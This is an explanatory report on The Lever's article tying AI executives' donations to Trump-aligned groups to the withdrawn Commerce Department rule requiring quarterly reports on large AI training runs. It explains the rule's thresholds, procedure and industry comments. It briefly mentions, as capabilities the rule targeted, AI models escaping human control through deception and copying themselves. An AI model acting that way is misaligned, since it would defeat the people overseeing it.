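# The Lever's report on AI executives' donations and the withdrawn AI reporting rule

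## What The Lever reported, and the background needed to follow it

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies developing the largest AI models, and owners of the largest computing clusters, to report to it every quarter on their work and safety tests. The proposal never became binding, and the Trump administration withdrew it in December 2025.

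In September 2026 The Lever, a US investigative news outlet, published "AI regulation was coming. Then Trump killed it", by its reporter Freddy Brewster. Brewster argues that AI companies fought the proposed reporting rule while AI executives and investors gave millions to Trump's political operation, and that the rule was withdrawn as the donations came in.

The journalist David Sirota, a speechwriter on Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign, founded The Lever in 2020. The outlet is funded mainly by subscriptions and reports mostly on corporate influence over government, from a left-wing perspective. An article about tech money and Trump is typical of its coverage, which is relevant to the article's framing but not to whether a filing shows a given sum.

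The account of Brewster's article given here rests on Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026), a summary that the progressive news site published on September 25. It calls the article new, so The Lever probably published that day or shortly before. (The word "blockbuster" links to a post on X by Sirota, so the praise seems to have started with the outlet's own founder.)

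Brewster's timeline, as Raw Story relays it, begins with the rule's proposal on September 11, 2024. Federal officials said they needed the rule to prevent "dangerous accidents" that might injure or kill people. AI companies waged what Brewster calls a pressure campaign. Tech leaders began donating to pro-Trump groups in 2024 and made further donations after Trump took office in January 2025. That month, MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting him, received $5 million from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. It then received $9 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz in March, $5 million from Elon Musk in June, and $25 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife in September. Less than three months later, the rule was off the government's regulatory agenda.

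The four gifts total $44 million, less than the $50 million in the headline. Brewster also writes that the regulation was dead "within a year", but the withdrawal came fifteen months after the proposal. The phrase is accurate if the year starts with Trump's inauguration.

Much of the evidence is public, so anyone can check the dates and sums. Raw Story repeats The Lever's links to the proposed rule, its entry in the government's list of planned regulations, and MAGA Inc.'s records at the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that collects campaign finance reports. One of those links is a search of MAGA Inc.'s receipts for the surnames Andreessen, Brockman, Horowitz and Musk. The search shows what these people gave but not what other industries gave the same committee, which would help readers judge how much the AI money stood out.

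Brewster also suggests that the companies that fought the rule are hypocritical, describing them as "now claiming to have always welcomed federal regulation". The politics of AI had changed a lot by September 2026. Earlier that year, the technology newsletter Tech Brew had described a White House reversal on AI oversight and attributed it largely to two powerful new models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Much of what officials were considering, including safety evaluations and reporting on risky models, had been in the Biden-era policy that Trump undid in 2025.

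The Lever was also not the first to connect the donations with deregulation. In June, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), published on the technology site The Next Web, drew on Politico's reporting that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now thought his ad hoc crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed. Trump still resisted general rules. In September, he answered tech leaders' warnings about AI by saying that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

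### How a federal rule is made

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct how agencies use powers Congress has already granted, but it can't create new ones. The next president can revoke it with a signature.

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. The long order gave agencies instructions on many subjects, including civil rights, visas for skilled workers, and the labeling of AI-made content. In the small part relevant here, Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report on any "dual-use foundation model" they were developing or planned to develop, and to make owners of very large computing clusters report those clusters.

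The order defined such a model as one that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and was useful across a wide range of settings. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing those abilities.

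Congress had passed no law on AI reporting, so Biden used the Defense Production Act. That law, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, gives the president powers over industry for national defense, including the power to demand information from companies. Because this legal power came from the statute, the proposed rule did not automatically disappear when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, although it lost its political sponsor and the instruction behind it.

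To put companies under a standing duty, an agency normally has to make a rule, and the procedure has fixed steps:

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with its reasons.
2. For a set period, usually one or two months, anyone may send in comments. Companies, trade groups, academics and private citizens all do. The comments go into a public file called the docket.
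3. The agency considers the comments and answers the significant ones. It may change the text.
4. The agency publishes a final rule, which becomes binding on its effective date, usually at least 30 days later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs US export controls, wrote the reporting rule. BIS completed the first two steps but never published a final rule.

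Dropping a proposal is also much easier than repealing a final rule. An agency can mostly just stop work on a proposal, but to repeal a rule it has to go through the whole procedure again, with a new proposal, new comments, and reasons good enough to survive a lawsuit. So whatever influenced the Trump administration didn't need to be a strong influence, because doing nothing would also have kept the rule from taking effect.

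The rule's withdrawal appears in the Unified Agenda, a list of the regulations each agency is working on and the stage each has reached. When an agency gives up on a rule, the list can record it as withdrawn. The Agenda is a planning document, and an entry in it has no legal force of its own. The government publishes it only twice a year, normally in spring and fall, so the date of an edition may not be the date of the decision to withdraw a rule.

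### Super PACs and inaugural funds

US law limits what a person may give directly to a candidate for federal office to $3,500 per election in 2025 and 2026, and it bars corporations from giving to federal candidates. Super PACs get around both limits. They may take donations of any size from people or companies and spend them on advertising for or against candidates, as long as they give candidates nothing and do not coordinate their spending with them. Super PACs grew out of two 2010 court decisions, the Supreme Court's in *Citizens United v. FEC* and a lower court's that followed from it. Since then, corporations and the very rich have become a major and growing source of election money, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter rules on political money.

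Super PACs have to name their donors to the FEC, unlike "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without naming theirs. The disclosure can be slow. MAGA Inc. reported the January 2025 gift from Tools for Humanity in a filing dated July 31, 2025, more than six months later, so the committee's reports did not show the gift while Trump was setting his first AI policies.

All four gifts on Brewster's list came after Trump had won the 2024 election, and the Constitution bars him from winning another, so the money could not help elect him. Some accounts of the affair use the phrase "campaign donations" loosely for this reason. MAGA Inc. could still spend the money on congressional races or on advertising for Trump's agenda, and a president has obvious reasons to care about a large fund that supports him.

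A president-elect's inaugural committee raises an inaugural fund to pay for the ceremonies, balls and other events around the swearing-in. Companies may give, and the law sets no limit on the size of a gift. The committee has to disclose larger donors to the FEC within 90 days of the inauguration. Since the election is already over, donors are usually buying goodwill, and some come close to saying so. The AI search company Perplexity gave $1 million, and its chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, said he wanted the company to "be a good partner to the administration", according to GZERO Media's *AI companies splash the cash around for Trump’s inauguration fund*. Tech companies had given to earlier inaugurations, but never so unanimously, and in 2021 Biden reportedly took no money from them. GZERO Media suggested that the companies wanted federal contracts and, above all, to avoid strict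 regulation.

A third set of donations is easy to confuse with these two because some of the names are the same. Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million that AI companies and a few individuals, including Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz, had given to the industry's own super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. That money went to groups promoting candidates the industry likes, and it should not be added to the sums MAGA Inc. received.

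### The argument in five premises

Brewster tells a story, with dates and sums, and leaves much of the reasoning to the order of events. Written out as an argument, it has five premises:

1. **A rule was coming.** BIS had proposed to make AI developers report to the government.
2. **The industry opposed it.** AI companies and investors worked against the proposal.
3. **Industry figures gave money.** AI executives and investors gave millions to groups supporting Trump.
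4. **The administration dropped the rule.** The proposal was still alive when Trump took office, and his officials ended it.
5. **The money helps explain why.** Without the donations, the rule would have had a better chance of surviving.

The first four premises are claims about events, and documents can largely settle them, but some of the wording could mislead. "Coming" is a bit generous for a proposed rule that Biden's officials did not finish in the little more than four months between its publication and the change of president. "The industry" may also cover companies that wanted quite different things. The donors in the third premise need not be the opponents in the second, since one company can submit a critical comment while a person with a stake in another makes the donation.

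Filings can't establish the fifth premise, because they don't show why an official did something. The first four premises could all be true and the fifth false if the administration would have dropped the rule anyway. The quoted passages are fairly careful about this. Brewster writes that the regulation died "amid" a flood of tech money and a pressure campaign, leaving the reader to infer the connection. The title's claim that Trump "killed" the rule concerns only the fourth premise.

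Some retellings of the story were less careful. The French software developers' site Developpez.com summarized it in *Une réglementation sur l'IA était en passe d'être adoptée*. According to the article's full headline, Trump scuttled the rule after an influx of tech money. The summary names OpenAI among the rule's opponents and describes the millions as going to Trump's re-election campaign, with more after his victory, without clearly distinguishing between a campaign and a super PAC.

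The boldest version is a petition to Congress dated September 26, the day after Raw Story's summary. *Investigate the Pay-to-Play Killing of AI Safety Rules* is hosted by Resistbot, a service that sends users' messages to their representatives. It does not mention The Lever, but it tells the same story. The petition, written by a group called Progressive Action, alleges a "quid pro quo", meaning that the donors gave in return for a particular official act. That is a far stronger claim than the fifth premise, which requires only that the money had some influence.

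The petition also misdates the end of the rule. It says that Altman's company gave $5 million and that "nine days later" Trump signed an order scrapping the rule. The timing of the gift is about right, since Tech Policy Press, an online magazine about technology and democracy, also places it days before the inauguration. However, Trump revoked Biden's executive order that January, while the proposed rule stayed on the regulatory agenda until December. The petition partly reflects this when it says the rule was "formally buried" that month.

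The date of the administration's decision determines which of the four gifts to MAGA Inc. could have caused it. If the administration decided in December 2025, all four came first, including the Brockmans' $25 million. If it decided in January 2025, when it revoked Executive Order 14110, only the first gift came before the decision, and the other three, totaling $39 million, came afterward.

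## What the proposed rule would have required

BIS released the proposed rule on September 9, 2024, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), and the Federal Register (2024) published it two days later. The proposal is about five pages long and is mostly explanation. It would have added one section, little more than a page long, to the regulations BIS uses for its surveys of American industry.

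BIS runs those surveys under the Defense Production Act, often at the request of the Defense Department or another agency, to find out whether American companies can meet national defense needs. Most include questions about staff, supply chains, finances and production. The proposal would have made this kind of reporting an ongoing duty for a small number of AI companies.

### The two triggers

A company would have had to notify BIS if it was doing either of two things, or planned to do so within six months:

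- conducting a training run that used more than 10^26 computational operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros); or
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with networking of more than 300 gigabits per second between its machines and a theoretical maximum speed of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

The first number is a total, like the miles a car has driven, and the second is a speed. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. BIS specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, which is the industry's usual convention. Otherwise, a company could have halved its total by counting them as one. BIS also told companies to leave out "sparsity", a shortcut that lets chips skip some arithmetic and that chipmakers use to advertise higher speeds.

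The number of computing operations used to train a model is a useful, though rough, proxy for what the model can do, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and computing. A company can also calculate this number before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model for dangerous abilities. The EU's AI Act uses the same kind of threshold but sets it ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

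Biden's executive order had already set the threshold of 10^26 for training runs. It covered clusters only if their machines were in a single data center and networked at over 100 gigabits per second. BIS proposed to raise the networking figure to 300 and drop the single-site condition, so a cluster spread over several buildings could have counted if its connections were fast enough. BIS asked for comments on these numbers, which some organizations disputed, and expected to update them as the technology advanced. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, and BIS planned a separate survey for those models.

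In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote about training runs for dual-use foundation models, but the binding text covered "any AI model training run" above the threshold. Read literally, the text would have required a company training an enormous weather model to send a notice too, even though BIS's follow-up questions would have been about dual-use models. This would have mattered little in practice, since companies use this much computing mostly for general-purpose models. A more serious problem is that a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would have fallen below the threshold even if it was very good at cyberattacks.

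BIS defined a training run broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. That includes the main training and later adjustments, such as training on people's ratings of the model's answers. But BIS did not explain whether a company should add together the computing used in each stage. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for the main training and 3 × 10^25 afterward, the total would be above the threshold, but neither stage would be on its own. The question has become more important since 2024 because developers now use much more computing in the later stages.

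The reporting duty would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organization formed under US law, including its foreign branches, so an American company could not have avoided it by training abroad. It would have covered universities and nonprofit research centers on the same terms as businesses. If a startup trained on rented chips, it would have had to report the training run, and the company that bought the chips would have had to report the cluster.

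### From notice to answers

The procedure had five parts:

1. By January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 each year, the company emails BIS a list of the reportable activities it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends back questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer them.
3. If the notice or the answers are incomplete, BIS tells the company, which has 14 days to send a corrected version. BIS can repeat this until it has everything.
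4. If BIS wants the answers clarified, the company has 7 days to respond, but it can ask for more time.
5. A company with nothing new to report confirms this by email every quarter. After seven such quarters in a row it can stop, until it again has something to report.

All the deadlines were for companies. BIS did not commit itself to sending its questions by any particular date.

The rule would not have given BIS the power to approve, delay or stop anything. A company could have started its training run on schedule whatever it told the government. It would not have had to meet a safety standard or run any particular test. The rule would have protected people only indirectly, by giving officials information they could act on with other powers, though Raw Story's headline calls it a "major safeguard".

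The proposal contained no penalties of its own. Under the Defense Production Act, willfully refusing to supply required information is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but the prison term might deter an executive.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them technology companies with ample resources. It estimated that compliance would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about two and a half full-time employees. Split equally, that would have been about 333 hours a year (83 a quarter) for each of 15 companies, or 1,000 hours a year for each of five.

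BIS did not show how it reached the estimate, and agencies have an incentive to make their own rules look cheap. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would have been a small expense for companies that spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run. If AI investors gave money to kill the rule, they were more likely worried about handing over secrets, or about stricter rules that might follow once the government had the information, than about the cost of paperwork.

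### What BIS would have asked

BIS planned to write its questions after it received each notice. They had to address four topics:

- the company's current and planned work on training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, including how it protects the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owns and possesses the model weights (the numbers a model has learned, which are all that someone needs to run a copy of it), and how the company protects them;
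- the results of red-team testing, along with what the company has done to meet its safety objectives, such as fixing problems that the tests revealed;
- any other information about the safety and reliability of the models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

The test results BIS wanted included those on whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, whether it could find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and whether it could copy or spread itself. A company would have had to report only the results it had. If it had never tested its model for help with biological weapons, it would have had nothing to report on that subject, though BIS could have inferred that it hadn't run such tests.

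BIS reserved the right to ask about topics beyond these four, and it could have changed the questions from quarter to quarter without another round of public comment. This discretion was probably more worrying to companies than the quarterly email.

The list also left out the location and total computing power of each large cluster, which Biden's order had told Commerce to collect. All four topics are about models. A company that owned a large cluster but developed no models would have had to notify BIS of the cluster, and BIS would have had to use its freedom to add questions to find out where it was.

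The public would not have seen the companies' answers. BIS promised to keep everything they submitted confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. BIS recognized that the information would be "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

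The French summary *Une réglementation sur l'IA était en passe d'être adoptée*, citing The Lever, describes the rule as making AI companies report their experiments ("signaler leurs expériences") to federal regulators. This is too broad, because AI developers run large numbers of small training runs to try out ideas, and nearly all of them use far less than 10^26 operations and would not have triggered a notice. The description is more accurate for red-team tests, which are experiments in the ordinary sense, and a company that had triggered the rule would also have been asked a broad question about its development work. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, gives a better short description. It mentions quarterly notices about model training and computing clusters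 above set thresholds, and quarterly confirmations from companies with nothing to report.

### A worked example

The two triggers are easier to compare when converted into numbers of chips. This comparison assumes that one chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip in 2024, when it works with 16-bit numbers. It also assumes that a training run achieves 40% of that speed, because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data and for one another. Real figures vary from run to run.

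A cluster of these chips reaches the threshold at 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips. The 40% figure doesn't affect this count, because BIS used the theoretical maximum, but it does affect how long a training run takes. At 40% of the maximum, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^26 operations. With 20,000 chips, the same run takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

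| Number of chips | Theoretical maximum, in operations per second | Is the cluster reportable? | Time needed for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 × 10^18 | No | About 19 months |
| 20,000 | 2 × 10^19 | No | About 5 months |
| 100,000 | 10^20 | Right at the threshold | About 29 days |
| 200,000 | 2 × 10^20 | Yes, if the networking is fast enough | About 14 days |

A company with 20,000 chips would therefore have had to report a five-month training run but not its cluster. A cloud company acquiring 200,000 fast-networked chips would have had to report the cluster even if it only rented the chips to small customers who trained no large models.

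The number of chips needed to reach the cluster threshold depends on the type of arithmetic, which BIS did not specify. Many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. At the 8-bit speed, it would take about 50,000 of the chips in this example to reach the threshold.

Suppose the company with 20,000 chips plans to start its run on September 1. Its January 15 notice covers plans up to July 15, so it doesn't include the run. The April 15 notice covers plans up to October 15, so the company has to include the run, four and a half months before it begins. If BIS sends its questions on May 1, the answers are due on May 31. BIS could then know how the company intends to protect the run by the time it starts.

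BIS could not yet know what the model would be able to do, because training would last until late January. The company would report test results later, when it answered questions that followed another quarterly notice. It might already have released the model by then, because the proposed rule did not require it to delay release until it had submitted the reports.

A company could also have decided on a training run and finished it between two notices. If a company with 100,000 chips decided on July 20 to start a run on August 1, it could have finished around August 30, with no notice due until October 15. The proposal was a little unclear about whether the company would then have had to report the run. BIS explained that reports would cover the past quarter as well as the next six months, but the binding instructions for the notice referred only to planned activities. Companies seldom arrange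 runs of this size in twelve days, so this was probably more a drafting problem than a useful loophole.

### Why BIS wanted the information

BIS justified the proposed rule almost entirely on national defense grounds. It had to, because it was relying on a law about industry and national defense, and some critics thought the law did not authorize the rule.

BIS justified the rule partly by arguing that the American defense industry would need advanced AI to keep up with other countries, so the government should know how many companies were building such models or had the hardware to do so. Officials could then decide whether to stimulate development. This purpose is surprising because both supporters and opponents tend to discuss the rule as a restraint on AI.

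BIS also wanted to know whether the models were reliable enough to use in defense products and whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them. Finally, it wanted the government to prepare for foreign adversaries or non-state groups using AI to develop weapons and other dangerous technologies.

Brewster's quotations come from the discussion of reliability. In Raw Story's account of the passage, federal officials wanted the rule to protect against "dangerous accidents" that "could result in injury or even loss of life". Both phrases appear in the same sentence of the Federal Register, but Brewster joined two separate parts of it. BIS first warned that products with these models built in might behave unpredictably, "potentially resulting in dangerous accidents". It then added that the government would have difficulty using unreliable products where there was little margin for error,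 including in "defense-related activities" where accidents could injure or kill people.

So the deaths BIS mentioned were in defense work. Earlier in its explanation, it gave aircraft, tanks and missile launchers as examples of equipment whose makers use AI. Someone who knows only Brewster's version would more naturally imagine a chatbot or a self-directed AI system harming members of the public.

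His claim that officials wanted to prevent accidents is fairer than how he spliced the quotation. BIS wrote that the government had to act to make sure the models worked safely and reliably. But the reports would mainly have helped officials judge which models the defense industry could use and whether further action was needed.

Brewster could have made a stronger case from the same document without joining passages together. Its passages on biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication concern dangers to everyone, which are closer to what most people mean by AI safety.

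The proposed rule set no standards for safety or reliability. At most, officials could have learned from the reports where they might need some. The Bureau of Industry and Security nonetheless called the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability" when it announced the proposal.

### The survey of January 2024

BIS had already collected this kind of information once. On January 26, 2024, more than seven months before proposing the rule, it issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House announced in a fact sheet, presumably referring to this survey, that the administration had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful AI systems report to Commerce, especially on their safety tests.

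Outsiders know very little about the survey's results. BIS confirmed in the proposal that it had collected information through the survey, but it did not name the companies or say how many there were. The law that would have kept the quarterly reports confidential also protects the survey answers.

The estimate of zero to 15 companies may draw on those answers. If so, it is odd that the range starts at zero, because by September 2024 BIS should have known roughly what the leading developers were doing. Perhaps none of them had clearly crossed either threshold yet, or BIS kept the range wide to avoid revealing confidential information.

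The survey also shows that the government could get this information without the rule. The Defense Production Act lets it demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so BIS could in principle have sent out another survey whenever it wanted an update. Under the proposed rule, companies that had completed the first survey would have had to report only additions and changes.

The rule would have added regular reporting and a duty on companies to come forward on their own. To run a survey, BIS has to know which companies to ask, and it might miss a new company that had quietly rented 20,000 chips. Under the rule, that company would have broken the law if it trained a large enough model and didn't report it.

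### How many models exceed the threshold now

When BIS published the proposal, the threshold for training runs was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", according to the agency. It cited an April 2024 article by Epoch AI, which put the largest models of the time at 10^25 operations or more. Epoch AI also warned that the top models would pass 10^26 before the end of 2024 if the computing used in training kept growing fourfold a year.

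The forecast was only slightly early. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above the threshold was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated that its training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, more than four times the threshold. If Biden's officials had finished the rule before leaving office, one of the first companies with a reportable training run would have belonged to Musk, a donor on Brewster's list.

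By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but it gave only two of them, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, estimates above 10^26. It labeled its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, speculative because the true number could have been as low as 5 × 10^25. It could not give an estimate for some leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

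An exact count for late 2026 is hard to make because the leading developers mostly don't publish their training figures. The best guide is Epoch AI's May 2025 projection of about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. The 2027 figure was 10 in its more cautious scenario and 80 in its more aggressive one. If the middle projection was right, there are now nearly 30.

Epoch AI's projection covers notable, publicly known models from anywhere in the world, and it counts a model and the later versions built on it as one. The proposed rule would have applied only to US persons, but it would have included failed runs and models that companies never released, so the projection is not an estimate of how many reports BIS would have received. One company can also train several models, so 30 models could easily come from fewer than 15 companies.

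The number of models above 10^26 would have kept rising, however. Epoch AI's middle projection is 235 by 2030, with 61 in the cautious scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. Epoch AI concluded that regulators using a fixed threshold would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. BIS had expected to raise it, and noted that this might limit how many more companies the rule would reach.

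## Who supported and who opposed the rule

Brewster's second premise is that the AI industry fought the proposed rule. The best evidence on this is the docket, which closed to comments on October 11, 2024. In their comments, leading AI companies and their trade groups asked for changes, mostly fewer reports and better security. The clearest call to drop the rule came from a libertarian advocacy group that doesn't develop AI.

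### What the companies asked for

According to Raw Story, Brewster based his account of a "pressure campaign" by AI companies on documents The Lever reviewed. The French summary of his article, *Une réglementation sur l'IA était en passe d'être adoptée*, names OpenAI among the rule's opponents.

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, came to a different conclusion based on the comments themselves. Bullock wrote in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024) that a few leading AI developers had commented and that none objected to mandatory, ongoing reporting as such. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of every quarter, and requested more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions, and secure handling of its answers.

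OpenAI went a bit further and, by Bullock's account, asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Standardized questions would have limited what BIS could ask each quarter. The limit on purpose might have stopped BIS from using the answers for other purposes, such as deciding export controls.

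OpenAI wanted a narrower rule, but its wording wasn't hostile. The phrase "safe, reliable, and effective AI" comes from Biden's order. The Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit that supported the rule, quoted the same phrase in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) as an aim it strongly agreed with.

This comment doesn't support the claim that OpenAI opposed the requirement, but it also doesn't show that OpenAI wanted the rule. In October 2024 nobody knew who would win the election, and a company that expects a rule to pass will usually get more by asking for changes than by attacking it. Companies can also lobby officials in private, which wouldn't appear in the docket. Brewster's documents may record such lobbying, or they may be the same comments, interpreted less charitably.

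Bullock mentions no filing by Google, Microsoft, Meta or the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but he doesn't list every company that commented, so they may have filed too. He wrote that none of OpenAI's and Anthropic's competitors had voiced a fundamental objection.

Large companies often leave comments like these to trade associations, which can object on their behalf without embarrassing any one member. The associations' comments were also fairly mild. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, said in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) that it wanted to support BIS's efforts. It asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. The Software & Information Industry Association, which has nearly 400 members, asked for the same reporting frequency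 in its *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, wanted only annual reports. None of the three asked BIS to withdraw the rule or questioned its legal authority.

SIIA appears to have seen BIS's confidential January 2024 survey, and its letter gives a rare hint of what the survey asked. The association wanted room for longer answers on several topics, including "pauses" in developing or deploying a model and the role of outside evaluators. It also warned that the benchmarks BIS collected to measure general performance were imperfect and would soon change.

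The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), part of the political network built by the Koch family, opposed the rule outright. It called on BIS to withdraw the rule, arguing that it would add red tape, put trade secrets at risk and misuse emergency powers. The foundation does not fit Brewster's story well, because its sister super PAC had backed Nikki Haley against Trump in the 2024 Republican primaries.

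### The objections and the replies

Some critics thought computing power was a poor proxy for danger. The Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* that a model trained with a lot of computing power might be harmless while a smaller one was dangerous. It wanted BIS to set thresholds based on what models can do. The government's own AI Safety Institute had taken that approach in draft guidelines two months earlier.

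Most supporters conceded that the measure was crude. The Center for AI Policy backed it as an "interim and evolving threshold". In its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the youth advocacy group Encode Justice called it probably the best proxy available, but said BIS should modify or replace it as soon as possible.

The stronger objection to a threshold based on performance is that BIS would have lost its advance notice and that companies would have run the tests that decided whether they had to report.

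Mozilla (2024), the organization behind the Firefox browser, and Encode Justice both asked BIS to review the thresholds every six months. Mozilla wanted to keep the rule from covering smaller developers as computing got cheaper, while Encode Justice worried about dangerous models that needed less computing than the threshold. The trade associations didn't object to counting operations, but they wanted everyone to count them the same way, using principles published by the Frontier Model Forum, a group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

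On reporting frequency, all three trade groups said that BIS had badly underestimated the work. BIS's estimate came to 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said that a company would have to bring together lawyers and the teams that run its computers, build its models, test them and forecast demand. That's plausible, but none of the three groups offered its own estimate. The 333 hours was also the minimum BIS expected per company, since fewer companies would each have had a larger share of the work, but the Chamber called it the maximum.

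The Center for AI Policy supported quarterly reports and considered their cost minimal compared with that of developing large models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, suggested adjusting the frequency to the typical length of large training runs (*Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC*, 2024).

Annual reports would have left a gap in coverage that none of the trade groups mentioned. Each notice covered the next six months, so two a year were enough to cover the whole year. If companies reported only in January, one could plan a large training run for the fall and finish it before BIS learned of it. To prevent this, BIS would have had to make each notice cover twelve months.

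Nearly everyone agreed that secrets could leak. BIS wanted companies to notify it by email, and SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment does little good if the sender emails the password to the same inbox and a hacker gets in. The worry was reasonable, since hackers based in China had broken into the email account of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, in 2023. SIIA proposed a secure portal, and the Center for AI Policy, on the other side of the debate, proposed an encrypted file-sharing platform.

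The trade groups also wanted BIS to explicitly exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. BIS had already promised confidentiality under the Defense Production Act, so an explicit exemption would mostly have made that promise harder to get around. BIS could have addressed nearly all of these concerns in the final rule.

Mozilla and the Center for Data Innovation criticized how the proposal treated open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some of these models come from loose groups of volunteers. Mozilla asked what obligations an American would have to BIS after contributing to such a project in their free time, perhaps without knowing who ran it or what the organizers planned. The Center for Data Innovation said that asking who "owns" or "possesses" the weights makes little sense for a shared project.

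Volunteer developers were far below the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Even Llama 3.1, the largest open model from an American company at the time, took about 3.8 × 10^25 by Meta's own figure. Reaching the threshold would take about 20,000 chips running for five months, so a developer would know it was using that much computing power.

The greater risk was to people who adapt open models. The proposal left unclear whether BIS would add up the computing from every stage of training. If it did, a hobbyist making a small change to a very large open model might have had to report it. CCIA asked for a list of activities that would not count as training, which could have solved the problem.

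Mozilla's larger fear was that BIS would one day use its export controls against open models, although the proposal did not mention this. Mozilla did not oppose reporting, and it asked BIS to collect more information, including the data that companies trained their models on and how those models performed in bias tests.

Only the legal objection, if correct, would have stopped the rule by itself. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation argued that the Defense Production Act is an emergency law and that AI was not an emergency. Bullock notes that several prominent Republicans had made similar criticisms of Biden's order. Officials had used the relevant part of the act, section 705, mainly for one-time surveys of particular industries (including one of the AI industry in 1994), but under the proposed rule they would have collected information indefinitely. As early as 1992, when he renewed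 the act, President George H. W. Bush complained that using section 705 in peacetime would intrude on American business owners and workers.

Bullock still thought the rule was legal. Section 705 lets the president obtain whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to carry out the act, and it does not require surveys to end. Congress has also widened the act's definition of national defense to include critical infrastructure, energy and space. Presidents of both parties have used the act well beyond weapons production, for example to supply California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis.

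He may have been a little too confident, because in June 2024 the Supreme Court had ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so a judge would have interpreted the act independently. The words "in his discretion" would still have helped BIS. The lawsuit would also have needed a plaintiff, probably one of the companies that had to report, and none seemed eager to sue. Both Bullock and the Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to authorize the reports explicitly, which would have settled the legal question. Writing shortly before the 2024 election, Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule unless the next administration scrapped it.

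### What supporters wanted to add

Supporters mainly argued that the government couldn't respond to dangers it didn't know about. Companies already shared some safety information voluntarily, but they decided what to share and when. Bullock thought BIS would also learn from the reports which information mattered, something it would need to know before anyone could write stricter rules. Encode Justice argued that the armed forces would adopt AI faster if they could trust it. The Center for AI Policy admitted that reporting didn't guarantee responsible behavior, since a company could file perfect reports and still rush out a badly tested model.

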